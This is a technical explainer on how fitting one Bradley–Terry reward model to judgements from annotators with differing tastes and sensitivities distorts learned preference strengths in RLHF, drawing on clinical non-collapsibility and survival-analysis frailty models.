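# How pooling diverse annotators into one reward model distorts learned preference strength

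## How a reward model learns from comparisons, and where annotators differ

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how good people would judge the response to be. Developers fit it to human judgements and then use its scores to train a language model, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The judgements come from hundreds or thousands of annotators, but the standard method fits a single reward function, called a pooled reward model, to all the judgements as if one person had made them all.

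When annotators disagree, pooling their judgments raises the questions of whose opinion wins and whether the gap between two scores still measures how strongly anyone prefers one response to the other. The size of the gap matters because the later training step pushes the language model harder toward a response that leads by 3 than toward one that leads by 0.3.

### From choices to a reward

In the method that *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes, a person picks the better of two candidate responses, and developers train the reward model so that differences in its rewards predict the picks. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from a public dataset. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking for recent changes. The annotator preferred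 the second answer. Much of the method's appeal is that annotators don't have to write an ideal answer or give either response a numerical score.

The statistics are older than language models. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952, and Agresti (1992) illustrates the setting with wine-tasters who compare brands of chardonnay two at a time. Each item has a score, and the difference between two scores gives the log-odds that a taster prefers one item to the other. For language models, let d be the reward difference: the reward of response A minus the reward of response B to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model then sets

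P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of d. A difference of 0 means an even split, 1 means 73% of choices go to A, 2 means 88%, and 3 means 95%. Beyond that the curve is nearly flat, and going from 3 to 5 adds only about four percentage points.

Fitting uses the formula to infer rewards from the annotators' choices. For each comparison, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. If A's current reward is 1 higher than B's, a label for A adds 0.31 to the total loss and a label for B adds 1.31. The optimiser adjusts the rewards until the total stops falling. With many labels on one pair and no other constraint, it stops when the predicted share of labels for A equals the observed share. If 73 of 100 labels favour A, the fitted difference in reward is log(73/27), or about 1.

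Most pairs get a single label, so the model has to generalise from similar pairs. Developers usually build the reward function from a pretrained language model, replacing its output layer with one that returns a score. If they train only that layer and keep the features fixed, the fit is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features, as Liu and colleagues point out.

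The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so training can recover only those differences. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the predicted choices. Rawat (2026) illustrates this in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* with a toy problem about keeping or replacing an engine. The recovered rewards are 0.76 too low at low mileage and 0.10 too high at high mileage, but the difference between keeping and replacing is exactly right in both cases.

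The unit of d comes from an assumption about noise. One derivation of the model supposes that an annotator perceives each response's reward plus a random error, and picks the response with the higher perceived value. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that the logistic curve corresponds to errors with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve; other error distributions would give other curves. By convention, the scale of that distribution is 1, so the difference between two errors has a standard deviation of about 1.8. A reward difference of 1 is therefore a little over half a standard deviation of this noise, and has no fixed meaning as an amount of satisfaction. If annotators became twice as noisy while their opinions stayed the same, every fitted difference would halve.

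### What pooling drops

Now let the annotators differ. Each annotator i has a personal reward function rᵢ and a personal difference dᵢ for the pair, so that

P(annotator i prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−dᵢ))

The pooled model uses the same formula without the annotator index i, which is how Raj (2026) describes the standard objective in *PEBS*. With one label per person, nothing in the data distinguishes 100 people who would each pick A 73% of the time from 100 people of whom 73 would always pick A and 27 never would. Pooling assumes that annotators are interchangeable and that conflicting labels are noisy readings of one shared truth, as Halpern and colleagues explain.

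It helps to split an annotator's reward into parts:

rᵢ(response) = bᵢ + sᵢ × r(response) + tᵢ(response)

Here r is a reward function that everyone shares, bᵢ is the annotator's general leniency, sᵢ is a positive number for sensitivity, and tᵢ collects personal tastes. Subtracting B from A gives

dᵢ = sᵢ × d + tᵢ(A) − tᵢ(B)

Comparisons remove the effect of a rater's leniency, because someone who likes everything adds the same amount to both responses and the amount cancels. This is an advantage over ratings. Raj's experiment used data from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which participants scored responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Raj gave each of 1,394 raters a personal offset and slope to convert reward-model output into slider scores, and drew both toward the population average to limit overfitting. Prediction error for the scores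 fell by 8.58% compared with using one offset and slope for everybody. The share of pairs that the model ranked correctly stayed at 68.34%, because shifting a scale or stretching it by a positive factor cannot change which of two responses scores higher.

Sensitivity variation means that annotators share a ranking but differ in how sharply their choices follow it. For a pair with a shared difference of 1, an annotator with a sensitivity of 3 picks A 95% of the time. An annotator with a sensitivity of 0.3, who may be in a hurry or lack the knowledge to judge well, picks A 57% of the time. Liu and colleagues call a personal multiplier of this kind a common way to model annotator differences, but they note that it is limited because it gives each person a single number, though the same person may be reliable on some prompts and much less so on others.

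Raj's slopes measure how widely a rater moves a slider, which is related to sensitivity but not the same. Verbal labels such as "slightly better" also depend on each annotator's calibration, as *ResponseRank* (2025) observes, so asking people how strongly they feel doesn't remove differences in how they use the scale.

Taste variation occurs when annotators value different things. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular reply about giving it time. For this pair of replies, dᵢ is positive for some annotators and negative for others, which no positive multiplier can produce. A contested pair is one on which annotators' reward differences vary widely. The South African question is probably not contested, because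 people who know the answer lean the same way, and annotators otherwise differ in whether they know it or check it.

Statisticians often treat these personal departures as annotator random effects, with each person's sensitivity and tastes drawn from a population distribution. Unlike choice noise, these stay the same from one comparison to the next. Suppose the labels on a pair split evenly. If every annotator chooses at random, the same person asked twice will give conflicting answers half the time. If half the annotators always choose A and the other half always choose B, nobody contradicts themselves, but two randomly drawn people still disagree half the time. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that, in general, subtracting the disagreement rate within one annotator from the rate between annotators leaves a quantity that reflects only the persistent differences.

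### How much real annotators differ

For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 participants born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and could choose controversial subjects. In a survey beforehand, participants largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness matter, with average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. They disagreed more about whether a model should share their values, with a mean score of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

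Some of the later disagreement could reflect different people asking different questions. To check this, the researchers looked for near-identical prompts from different participants, such as a cluster around "Does God exist?" written by seven religious and seven irreligious people, and found that preferences still differed. They also report that no model in the US sample was the top choice more than 45% of the time. This is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems, because a majority is hard to reach when participants usually choose among four models.

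Zhang and colleagues ran a more controlled survey, with 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. The researchers selected three of the four to express opposite poles of some value, such as religious tradition and secular reason, or a balance between them. In every country, preferences had a single peak near the balanced position, with substantial numbers of people far from it in each direction, so they were widely spread but not split into two camps. Because the researchers chose responses that were likely to divide people, the spread is likely to be smaller on ordinary pairs of responses.

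One reason is that ordinary pairs rarely offer the choice. When the same researchers sampled four responses at a time from current models in the usual way, only 15% of the sets, on average, held even one reply with traditional values. A dataset built from such samples can look more harmonious than the people who labelled it. For their own dataset, Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues prompted a model to produce deliberately different responses. They compare it with PRISM and with HH, Anthropic's older collection of judgements on helpfulness and harmlessness:

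| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Labels traceable to annotators | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

HH does not record which annotator made each comparison, so a reward model trained on it has to pool them. PRISM identifies its annotators, but two of them rarely saw the same responses. Community Alignment identifies its annotators and includes responses that several of them judged. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 also contain several people's judgements of the same material.

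Demographic labels are a poor substitute for the index, at least for how people use a rating scale. Raj tested the personal offsets and slopes in PRISM against age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English. Only the association between gender and the offset survived correction for multiple tests, and it accounted for 1.8% of the variance.

### Three meanings of preference strength

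In the grieving user example, half the annotators might favour the religious reply by 3 and the other half the secular reply by 1. How strongly, then, do people prefer the religious reply?

The difference is 3 for half of the annotators and −1 for the other half, so the population-average difference is 1. The two halves have choice probabilities of 95% and 27%, which average to 61% for a randomly drawn annotator. The pooled log-odds are the log-odds of 61%, or 0.45, and this is the value that a flexible pooled reward model fits for the pair.

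The restriction to one pair matters because a reward is a single number per response, so the fitted difference between A and C has to equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* states that Bradley–Terry rewards can reproduce a set of log-odds only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of responses. Mixed populations easily violate this condition. If the same two halves feel about B and C just as they feel about A and B, their differences between A and C are 6 and −2. The pooled log-odds are then 0.45 for A over B, 0.45 for B over C, and only 0.23 for A over C. No reward function fits all three, so the trained model can only approximate them.

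Whether 0.45 is biased depends on what it is meant to estimate. It is exactly right as a forecast of how a random annotator will choose, but it is less than half the average strength of preference, and it is wrong for every individual annotator.

People who complain of distortion are usually comparing the learned reward difference with the population average, and the usual justification is utilitarian. Halpern and colleagues define the utilitarian welfare of a response as its mean reward across the population, so the average difference is the welfare gained by giving A instead of B. They also show that vote shares do not determine this average. Because the logistic function is nonlinear, two populations can vote identically and still have different averages. A population in which everybody favoured the religious reply by 0.45 would produce the same 61% as the divided one, but its average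 difference would be less than half as large.

One objection to a plain average is that it gives extra weight to people who choose consistently, because each annotator's difference is measured relative to that annotator's own choice noise. It is hard to see why consistency should give anyone more influence. Another objection concerns fairness. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with a response worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them, is higher for the first response.

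Kirk and colleagues doubt that satisfying preferences amounts to well-being, citing participants who want human-like chatbots despite evidence of harm. Rawat adds that an average over an unrepresentative group of contractors isn't society's average. Liu and colleagues see the central statistical challenge as deciding what to estimate before fitting a richer model. The target could be an average, a subgroup's utility, a personal one or some robust aggregate.

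These objections concern whether a language model should aim for the average. We can still use the average as a benchmark, as long as we state that we are doing so. Relative to that benchmark, the religious reply's 0.45 is attenuated, meaning that the pooled log-odds are closer to zero than the population-average difference.

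## The mathematics of averaging over annotators who differ

In the grieving-user example, the two halves of the population had differences of 3 and −1. These average 1, but a flexible pooled model fits 0.45 because the logistic curve flattens at larger differences. If every annotator had a difference of 1, 73% of choices would go to the religious reply. Raising half the annotators from 1 to 3 adds only 22 percentage points to their rate, while lowering the other half from 1 to −1 takes 46 points off theirs. The average difference is still 1, but the overall share of choices going to the religious reply falls to 61%.

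### Two equal camps

Write t for the population-average difference and e for the distance of each camp from it, so that half the annotators have t + e and the other half t − e. The share of choices for A is the mean of two logistic functions. Put them over the common denominator D = (1 + exp(−t−e)) × (1 + exp(−t+e)), and the shares become

share for A = (1 + exp(−t) cosh e) / D

share for B = (exp(−2t) + exp(−t) cosh e) / D

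Here cosh e is the average of exp(e) and exp(−e). It equals 1 when e is 0 and grows as the camps move apart. Dividing one share by the other, multiplying top and bottom by exp(t) and taking the logarithm gives

pooled log-odds = ln[(exp(t) + cosh e) / (exp(−t) + cosh e)]

When e is 0, the fraction equals exp(t), so the pooled log-odds equal t. When t is positive, the fraction is greater than 1. As the camps separate, cosh e grows, and because it is added to both the numerator and the denominator, the fraction moves closer to 1 and its logarithm closer to 0. The logarithm stays positive because exp(t) is larger than exp(−t). The same argument holds for negative t with A and B swapped. Disagreement of this kind therefore weakens the pooled preference without changing its direction.

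With the average held at 1, the loss grows quickly:

| Differences in the two camps | Share choosing A | Pooled log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 73% | 1.00 |
| 2 and 0 | 69% | 0.80 |
| 3 and −1 | 61% | 0.45 |
| 4 and −2 | 55% | 0.20 |
| 5 and −3 | 52% | 0.08 |

### Any symmetric spread of tastes

The populations that Zhang and colleagues surveyed did not fall into two camps, and other real populations need not either. The result also holds for any distribution that is symmetric around its average, t. Each annotator at t + e can be paired with one at t − e. By the formula above, if t is positive, each pair's mean choice probability is above one half and no higher than the probability for a single annotator at t. The population's probability is an average over these pairs, so it lies in the same range. If any annotator differs from t, the pooled log-odds are strictly between 0 and t.

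*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a different proof that, with symmetric tastes, the mean choice probability exceeds one half exactly when the average difference is positive. The probability is exactly one half when the average difference is zero, and it rises if everyone's difference rises by the same amount.

The differences between annotators' opinions of A and B must be symmetric, which is a stronger condition than symmetric opinions of each response. Suppose three equally common types of annotator depart from the average opinion of A by −1, 0 and 1, and from the average opinion of B by 0, 1 and −1 respectively. Opinions of each response are symmetric, but the differences (A minus B) depart from their average by −1, −1 and 2, which are not symmetric.

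### How much is lost

Symmetry settles the direction of the bias and leaves its size open. There is an exact answer in the probit model, which replaces the logistic function with Φ, the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. This amounts to assuming that choice noise is normal. Let the annotators' differences also be normal, with mean d and standard deviation s, and use the standard deviation of the noise as the unit for both. A random annotator picks A when d plus a personal departure plus noise is greater than zero. The departure and the noise are independent normal variables, so their sum is normal with variance 1 + s², and

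P(A preferred to B) = Φ(d / √(1 + s²))

A pooled probit model treats disagreement between annotators as additional noise, so it learns d/√(1 + s²) instead of d, where d is the average difference and s is the standard deviation of annotators' tastes divided by that of the noise. The model learns 71% of the average difference if tastes vary as much as the noise does (s = 1), and 45% if they vary twice as much (s = 2).

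The Bradley–Terry model has no equally neat formula, because a normal variable plus a logistic one has no simple distribution. But the logistic function of x lies close to Φ(cx), with c = 16√3/(15π), or about 0.588. Making that substitution, averaging as before and converting back gives

pooled log-odds ≈ d / √(1 + 0.346 s²)

where 0.346 is c² and s is now the standard deviation of the annotators' differences in log-odds. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015), in *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model*, set out this approximation and credit it to Zeger and colleagues, whose paper with that result, by Zeger, Liang and Albert, dates from 1988.

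The formula is accurate enough for most purposes when tastes are normally distributed. For a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, it gives pooled log-odds of 0.65, and numerical integration gives 0.61. For a mean of 3 and the same standard deviation, the figures are 1.94 and 1.90. The running example also has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, but its pooled log-odds are 0.45, because pooling shrinks the log-odds more when annotators split into two camps than when their tastes follow a normal distribution with the same spread.

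The shape stops mattering only when the spread is small. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, expand the logistic function, here written σ, around the average difference:

mean choice probability ≈ σ(d) + ½ σ″(d) × variance of the differences

The second derivative σ″, which measures how the curve bends, is negative for positive d and positive for negative d, so the correction always moves the probability toward one half. For camps at 1.5 and 0.5, the expansion gives 72.0%, which matches the exact share to one decimal place. For camps at 3 and −1, it gives 55%, while the exact share is 61%. The expansion is reasonably accurate when annotators disagree mildly, but becomes unreliable on the pairs where they disagree most.

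### Two coefficients with different meanings

Statisticians worked out most of this in other fields, usually for patients in hospitals or repeated answers from the same person. They distinguish the subject-specific coefficient, which describes how one individual's log-odds change, from the population-averaged coefficient, which describes how the log-odds of a randomly drawn individual change. For annotators, the average of the subject-specific coefficients is the population-average difference, and the population-averaged coefficient is the pooled log-odds.

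Pooling groups can make an effect look smaller than it is within each group, even when the sampling is sound. Suppose that 20% of smokers and 80% of non-smokers recover without a drug, and that the drug triples the odds of recovery in both groups. Recovery rises to 43% among smokers and 92% among non-smokers. In a trial with equal numbers of each, it rises from 50% to 68%, so the odds only roughly double. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) works through similar mixtures in pooled clinical trials, where this property is called non-collapsibility, and notes that the shortfall grows as patients' underlying risks vary more.

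*A Geometric Approach to Assess Bias Due to Omitted Covariates* (Neuhaus and Jewell, 1991) shows that leaving out a variable can bias a coefficient even if the variable is independent of everything in the model, so randomising the treatment does not prevent the bias. The direction of the bias depends on the geometry of the link function, which connects probabilities to the model's scores. If choice probabilities rose linearly with the scores, averaging over people would not cause this bias.

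The smaller coefficient is still the right one for forecasting the choices of new annotators. Pavlou and colleagues demonstrate the same point in a simulation where medical centres take the place of annotators. They generated 32,502 patients in 100 centres, gave six predictors a true coefficient of 1 each, and added a random effect for each centre. They repeatedly fitted models to 1,000 patients from 20 centres and tested the forecasts on patients from the remaining centres. A calibration slope of 1 means the forecasts are as spread out as they should be, and a lower slope means they are too extreme. With the strongest centre effects, a model that ignored the centres had a slope of 0.96. Forecasts from the larger, centre-specific coefficients, with the centre effect set to zero, had a slope of 0.79. Shrinking those coefficients by the approximate formula raised the slope to 0.96.

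Recovering the average from the vote requires an assumption about how people differ. Heagerty and Zeger (2000), in *Marginalized Multilevel Models and Likelihood Inference*, discuss a British survey that asked the same people over several years whether the government should regulate abortion. A population-averaged coefficient for religion compares the proportions holding a view in different religious groups, and its meaning does not change with the analyst's assumptions about hidden dispositions. The subject-specific coefficient compares people who share a hidden disposition, and Heagerty and Zeger found its estimates more sensitive to those assumptions. In the running example, likewise, pooled log-odds of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 2 imply an average difference of 1 if there are two equal camps, but about 0.7 if tastes are normally distributed.

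The analysis so far also assumes that annotators' tastes are unrelated to which pairs they see. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* let participants choose their own subjects, so the people who compared religious replies may well have been unusually interested in religion. *Semiparametric Dynamic Logit Model with Endogenous Networks* (2026) describes the consequence in a study of smoking, where an unmeasured taste for risk might raise both smoking and drinking. The pooled coefficient then mixes that correlation with the attenuation from averaging, and the net bias has no predictable sign. *Deviations from the population-averaged versus cluster-specific relationship for clustered binary data* presents several real datasets in which the attenuation does not appear as theory predicts. One cause is that cluster effects are confounded with the variable of interest. The paper suggests treating a departure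 as a sign that one of the model's assumptions is wrong. For reward models, this would mean comparing pooled and annotator-level fits on the same labels.

### When annotators differ only in sensitivity

Variation in sensitivity follows a different pattern. Suppose half the annotators have a sensitivity of 0.2 and the other half 1.8, so that the average is 1 and the population-average difference equals the shared difference d. On a pair with d = 0.5, the personal differences are 0.1 and 0.9. The two halves choose A 52% and 71% of the time, and the pooled log-odds are 0.48, almost equal to d. On a pair with d = 3, the personal differences are 0.6 and 5.4, the choice rates are 65% and 99.6%, and the pooled log-odds are 1.52, about half of d.

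| Shared difference | Pooled log-odds | Fraction kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 96% |
| 1 | 0.87 | 87% |
| 3 | 1.52 | 51% |
| 6 | 2.03 | 34% |
| 10 | 2.76 | 28% |

Pooling therefore compresses large differences and leaves small ones nearly intact. Near zero, the logistic curve is almost straight, so averaging causes little distortion. Far from zero, the sensitive half almost always votes for A, and nearly all the remaining votes for B come from the less sensitive half. The pooled log-odds then grow at the less sensitive half's rate, about 0.2 for each additional unit of d.

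This attenuation doesn't require symmetry. If d and every sensitivity are positive, all the personal differences are positive too. The logistic curve is concave for positive values, so by Jensen's inequality its average height at several points is lower than its height at the average point.

The assumption that sensitivities are positive may not always hold. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let sensitivity depend on annotator characteristics and allow values of zero or less for people who choose carelessly or even adversarially. Even a few such annotators limit how large the pooled log-odds can be. If 5% of annotators reliably choose the worse response, at most 95% can choose the better one, so the pooled log-odds can't exceed about 2.9, however much better that response is.

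If all sensitivities are positive, the vote share still rises with d, so a pair with a larger shared difference always has larger pooled log-odds. In principle, a single curve could convert the pooled log-odds back to d. But one reward function can't reproduce them exactly, because they aren't additive. Two successive steps of 3 have pooled log-odds of 1.52 each, which sum to 3.04, while the full step of 6 has only 2.03. The fitted rewards therefore depend on how many close and how many lopsided comparisons the training data contain.

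### Lopsided tastes can inflate a preference

When the differences are not symmetrically distributed, taste variation can make the pooled preference too strong. Suppose 80% of annotators have a difference of 1 and 20% have a difference of −3, as might happen with a joke that most readers mildly enjoy and a few find deeply offensive. The average difference is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The two groups choose A with probabilities 73% and 5%, so the overall share for A is 59% and the pooled log-odds are 0.38, nearly twice the average difference.

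Pooling obscures how strongly the minority feels. If 80% of annotators have a difference of +1 in favour of A and the other 20% have a difference of −1, the average is 0.6 and the pooled log-odds are nearly the same, at 0.57. Moving the minority from −1 to −3 lowers the average by 0.4. But those annotators already chose B 73% of the time and can't go beyond 100%, so the pooled log-odds drop by only 0.19. If the minority moves to −5, the average falls to −0.2, which favours B, while the pooled log-odds are still 0.35, so the pooled model favours A.

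Adding one more term to the expansion of Shirali and colleagues shows the two opposing effects. In the joke example, the variance term lowers the predicted share for A by 3 percentage points, while the next term, which depends on skewness (the lopsidedness of the distribution), raises it by 12. The expansion is rough at this spread, giving a share of 64% when the true share is 59%. Still, it explains why inflation is most likely on pairs with an average difference close to zero, where the variance term almost vanishes but the skewness term does not.

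### Why one correction factor is not enough

If pooling shrank every reward difference by the same factor, it would do little damage, because the ranking of responses would stay the same and multiplying by one constant would restore the original scale. Whether the shrinkage is uniform depends on what varies between annotators.

In the simulation by Pavlou and colleagues, each centre had its own baseline, which added the same amount of spread to every patient's log-odds, so all the coefficients shrank by about the same factor. The closest equivalent in comparisons of responses is a tendency to choose whichever reply appears first, which is stronger in some annotators than in others. If the order is randomised, this tendency adds the same spread to every pair. Even then, the shrinkage is only approximately uniform. When the variation is normal with a standard deviation of 2, pooling keeps 61%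 of a difference of 1 and 63% of a difference of 3. One distribution of personal effects, from survival analysis, makes the shrinkage exactly uniform.

Tastes don't behave like baselines, because they attach to features of the responses. Let each annotator's difference be a weighted sum,

dᵢ = wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + …

where x₁ is A's lead over B on the first feature and wᵢ₁ is the weight that annotator i gives it. The spread of dᵢ then depends on which features separate the two responses. Given how much more PRISM's participants disagreed about shared values than about factuality, it is reasonable to expect very different spreads on different features.

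Suppose every annotator gives factual accuracy a weight of 1, while their weights for religious tone are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5. If responses A and B differ only in accuracy, where A scores 2 points higher, every annotator's reward difference is 2, and the pooled log-odds of preferring A are also 2. If they differ only in religious tone, again by 2 points in A's favor, the reward differences still average 2 but have a standard deviation of 3, and the pooled log-odds are only 0.93. The pooled model therefore gives the gap in religious tone less than half the weight of the gap in accuracy, although annotators on average care about them equally. Doubling all the rewards would roughly correct the preference on religious tone but overstate the one on accuracy.

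Larger gaps in tone make the discrepancy worse. As the gap widens, each annotator's choice becomes nearly certain, and the share choosing A approaches the fraction of annotators who like religious tone at all, here 75%. The pooled log-odds therefore can't exceed about 1.1, even though the average difference keeps growing. Once individual choices are nearly certain, the vote share reflects how many annotators prefer A and contains almost no information about how strong their preferences are.

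Unequal shrinkage can also reverse the model's preference when features conflict. In a hypothetical third pair, A leads by 1.5 on accuracy and B leads by 2 on religious tone, so the average annotator prefers B by 0.5. A reward model trained on many pairs like the first two would count A's accuracy lead as 1.5 but B's tone lead as only 0.93, and would score A higher by 0.57. Votes on the third pair alone would still favour B, since the tastes are symmetric. The error arises because the model uses one additive score for features that shrink by different amounts.

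Aouad and colleagues find a similar distortion in how much influence each annotator has. They assume that rewards are weighted sums of features and that the feature differences between responses are normally distributed. The pooled weights are then proportional to an average of the annotators' own weights, in which each person counts according to the typical variance of their choices, p(1 − p), where p is their probability of choosing A. On a single pair, that variance is 0.20 for someone with a reward difference of 1 and 0.05 for someone with a reward difference of 3. As people's preferences get stronger, their influence approaches zero. They also find that the pooled estimate remains biased even when tastes are symmetric, as the third pair illustrates.

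A natural repair is to let the model learn how contested each response is. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, observe that the Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the reward difference. They study a model that gives each response a mean reward r and a spread s:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

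This formula allows a different amount of shrinkage for every pair. It also assumes that an annotator's opinion of one response is unrelated to their opinion of the other, which is more accurate for some pairs than others. Annotators may disagree sharply about religious replies in general, but someone who dislikes one will probably dislike the next. When both responses are religious, most of this disagreement cancels in the comparison, but the formula still adds the two spreads and shrinks the difference.

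A more basic problem with the model is that comparisons can't determine its scale. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying every mean and every spread by the same positive number leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Shirali and colleagues prove a broader limit on estimating the variance of annotators' differences on a pair, which their correction requires. No method that minimises an average loss over the data, as nearly all practical methods do, can reliably estimate this variance from votes that carry no information about who cast them.

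## What survival analysis shows about ignored individual differences

The distribution that makes shrinkage exactly uniform comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event such as death or relapse to happen. Its basic quantity is the hazard, the rate at which the event happens at a given moment among people who have not yet had it. If a treatment doubles that rate, the hazard ratio is 2. Most medical researchers estimate hazard ratios with the Cox model, which sets

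hazard at time t = h(t) × exp(βx)

where x is 1 for treated people and 0 for everyone else, h(t) is a baseline hazard of any shape, and β is the log hazard ratio.

People who get the same treatment still differ in ways that nobody recorded. Frailty is an unobserved multiplier on a person's hazard, so someone with a frailty of 3 has events at three times the usual rate. In *Nonproportional hazards and unobserved heterogeneity in clustered survival data*, Balan and Putter (2019) describe frailty as the combined effect of unobserved variables.

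### A comparison as a race

Suppose two responses race each other, and the annotator picks whichever finishes first. Response A finishes at a constant rate of exp(r_A) and response B at a constant rate of exp(r_B), where r_A and r_B are their rewards. While both are still running, A's share of the total finishing rate is

P(A finishes first) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, with the reward difference d as the log hazard ratio. The rates don't have to be constant. Shinozaki, Mansournia and Matsuyama (2017), in *On hazard ratio estimators by proportional hazards models in matched-pair cohort studies*, consider pairs of similar people in which only one person is exposed to a treatment or risk. The odds that the exposed person has the event first equal the hazard ratio, whatever baseline hazard the two share.

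The race is a mathematical device, not a description of how annotators think. It is equivalent to the Gumbel noise described earlier, because the negative logarithm of a response's exponential waiting time is its reward plus a Gumbel error. That sum is the response's perceived value, so the response that finishes first is the one with the higher perceived value.

Now give each annotator a frailty. If it multiplies both rates by the same number, every race ends sooner or later than before, but the number cancels from the fraction and the odds stay the same. A lenient annotator has this kind of frailty. If the annotator instead has independent frailties Z_A and Z_B for the two responses, they don't cancel, and the personal difference becomes

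dᵢ = d + log Z_A − log Z_B

The log-frailties represent annotators' personal tastes. When both log-frailties come from the same distribution, annotators' preference strengths are spread symmetrically around d, so by the earlier argument, pooling shrinks the learned preference strength toward zero.

### A population in which every difference halves

Hougaard (1984), in *Frailty Models Derived from the Stable Distributions*, proposed a family of frailty distributions built from the positive stable distributions. Each positive stable distribution has an index a between 0 and 1. If Z follows one of these distributions at its standard scale, the average of exp(−sZ) is exp(−s^a) for any positive s.

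That property solves the race exactly. For an annotator with frailty Z, the probability that A is still running at time t is exp(−Z × exp(r_A) × t). Averaged over annotators, it becomes exp(−exp(a × r_A) × t^a). Now measure time by t^a instead of t. A different clock can't change who finishes first, and on the new clock A has a constant rate of exp(a × r_A) and B a constant rate of exp(a × r_B). Because the two frailties are independent, the Bradley–Terry formula applies again, and

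pooled log-odds = a × r_A − a × r_B = a × d

With a = 0.5, pooling halves every difference. Hougaard showed that when waiting times follow Weibull distributions, which include the exponential, averaging over frailties with a stable distribution leaves them Weibull. Hougaard's *A Class of Multivariate Failure Time Distributions* (1986) shows more generally that hazards proportional for individuals stay proportional in the population, with a different constant.

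An index of 0.5 implies a lot of disagreement. The personal differences have a standard deviation of about 3.1, and on a pair with an average difference of 1, 35% of annotators lean toward B. A pooled reward model would still fit this population perfectly, because the pooled log-odds are differences between shrunken rewards and therefore sum to zero around every cycle of responses. A population of identical annotators with rewards half as large would produce the same vote shares on every pair, so with one label per person, no amount of data could distinguish the two populations. Balan and Putter note the same problem in survival data, where one event per person is not enough to identify a stable frailty.

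Other distributions shrink differences less evenly. The table compares the stable case with independent frailties drawn from an exponential distribution, a member of the gamma family that survival analysts often use.

| Average difference | Pooled, stable frailties (a = 0.5) | Pooled, exponential frailties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 (50% kept) | 0.67 (67% kept) |
| 3 | 1.50 (50% kept) | 2.06 (69% kept) |
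| 6 | 3.00 (50% kept) | 4.37 (73% kept) |

A more serious problem for uniform shrinkage is that it assumes an annotator's frailties for different responses are independent. If an annotator's frailty is the same for two religious replies, it cancels when they are compared, and pooling preserves the whole difference between them, but pooling would still halve the difference between a religious reply and a secular one.

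Hougaard chose the family partly for mathematical convenience and tried it on 1,140 hospital admissions after heart attacks. In the model, each patient's hazard was constant, so the death rate fell over time only because the frailest patients died first. The purely stable distribution was rejected for all patients together, but it fitted as well as the wider family for patients without heart failure. There is no particular reason to expect annotators' tastes to follow a stable distribution, so the exact result is best treated as a reference case.

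### What matching by pair recovers

Shinozaki and colleagues simulated matched pairs whose members shared a frailty, with its logarithm drawn from a standard normal distribution. Exposure doubled the hazard in every pair, so the true log hazard ratio was 0.693. The researchers then fitted a Cox model that ignored the pairing to a very large simulated dataset in which they observed everyone's event. The estimate was 0.437, or 63% of the true value, even though exposed and unexposed people had the same distribution of frailty.

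When we compare the two members of a pair, their shared frailty cancels, and the exposed member has the event first 67% of the time. If we instead compare an exposed person from one pair with an unexposed person from another, their frailties are independent and the share falls to 62%, or log-odds of 0.51. The Cox estimate is even lower because it gives more weight to late events, and by then exposure has removed many of the frailest people from the exposed group.

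In the 2,000 cohorts, some people left the study before their event, which statisticians call censoring. Shinozaki and colleagues compared three estimators. The stratified Cox model compares each person only with their partner, the frailty model estimates how much frailty varies between pairs, and the unstratified model ignores the pairs. These are the results with the least censoring:

| Estimator | Mean estimate (truth 0.693) | Standard deviation of estimates | 95% intervals that contain the truth |
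|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified by pair | 0.69 | 0.18 | 95% |
| Frailty model | 0.66 | 0.13 | 94% |
| Unstratified, robust standard errors | 0.50 | 0.10 | 52% |

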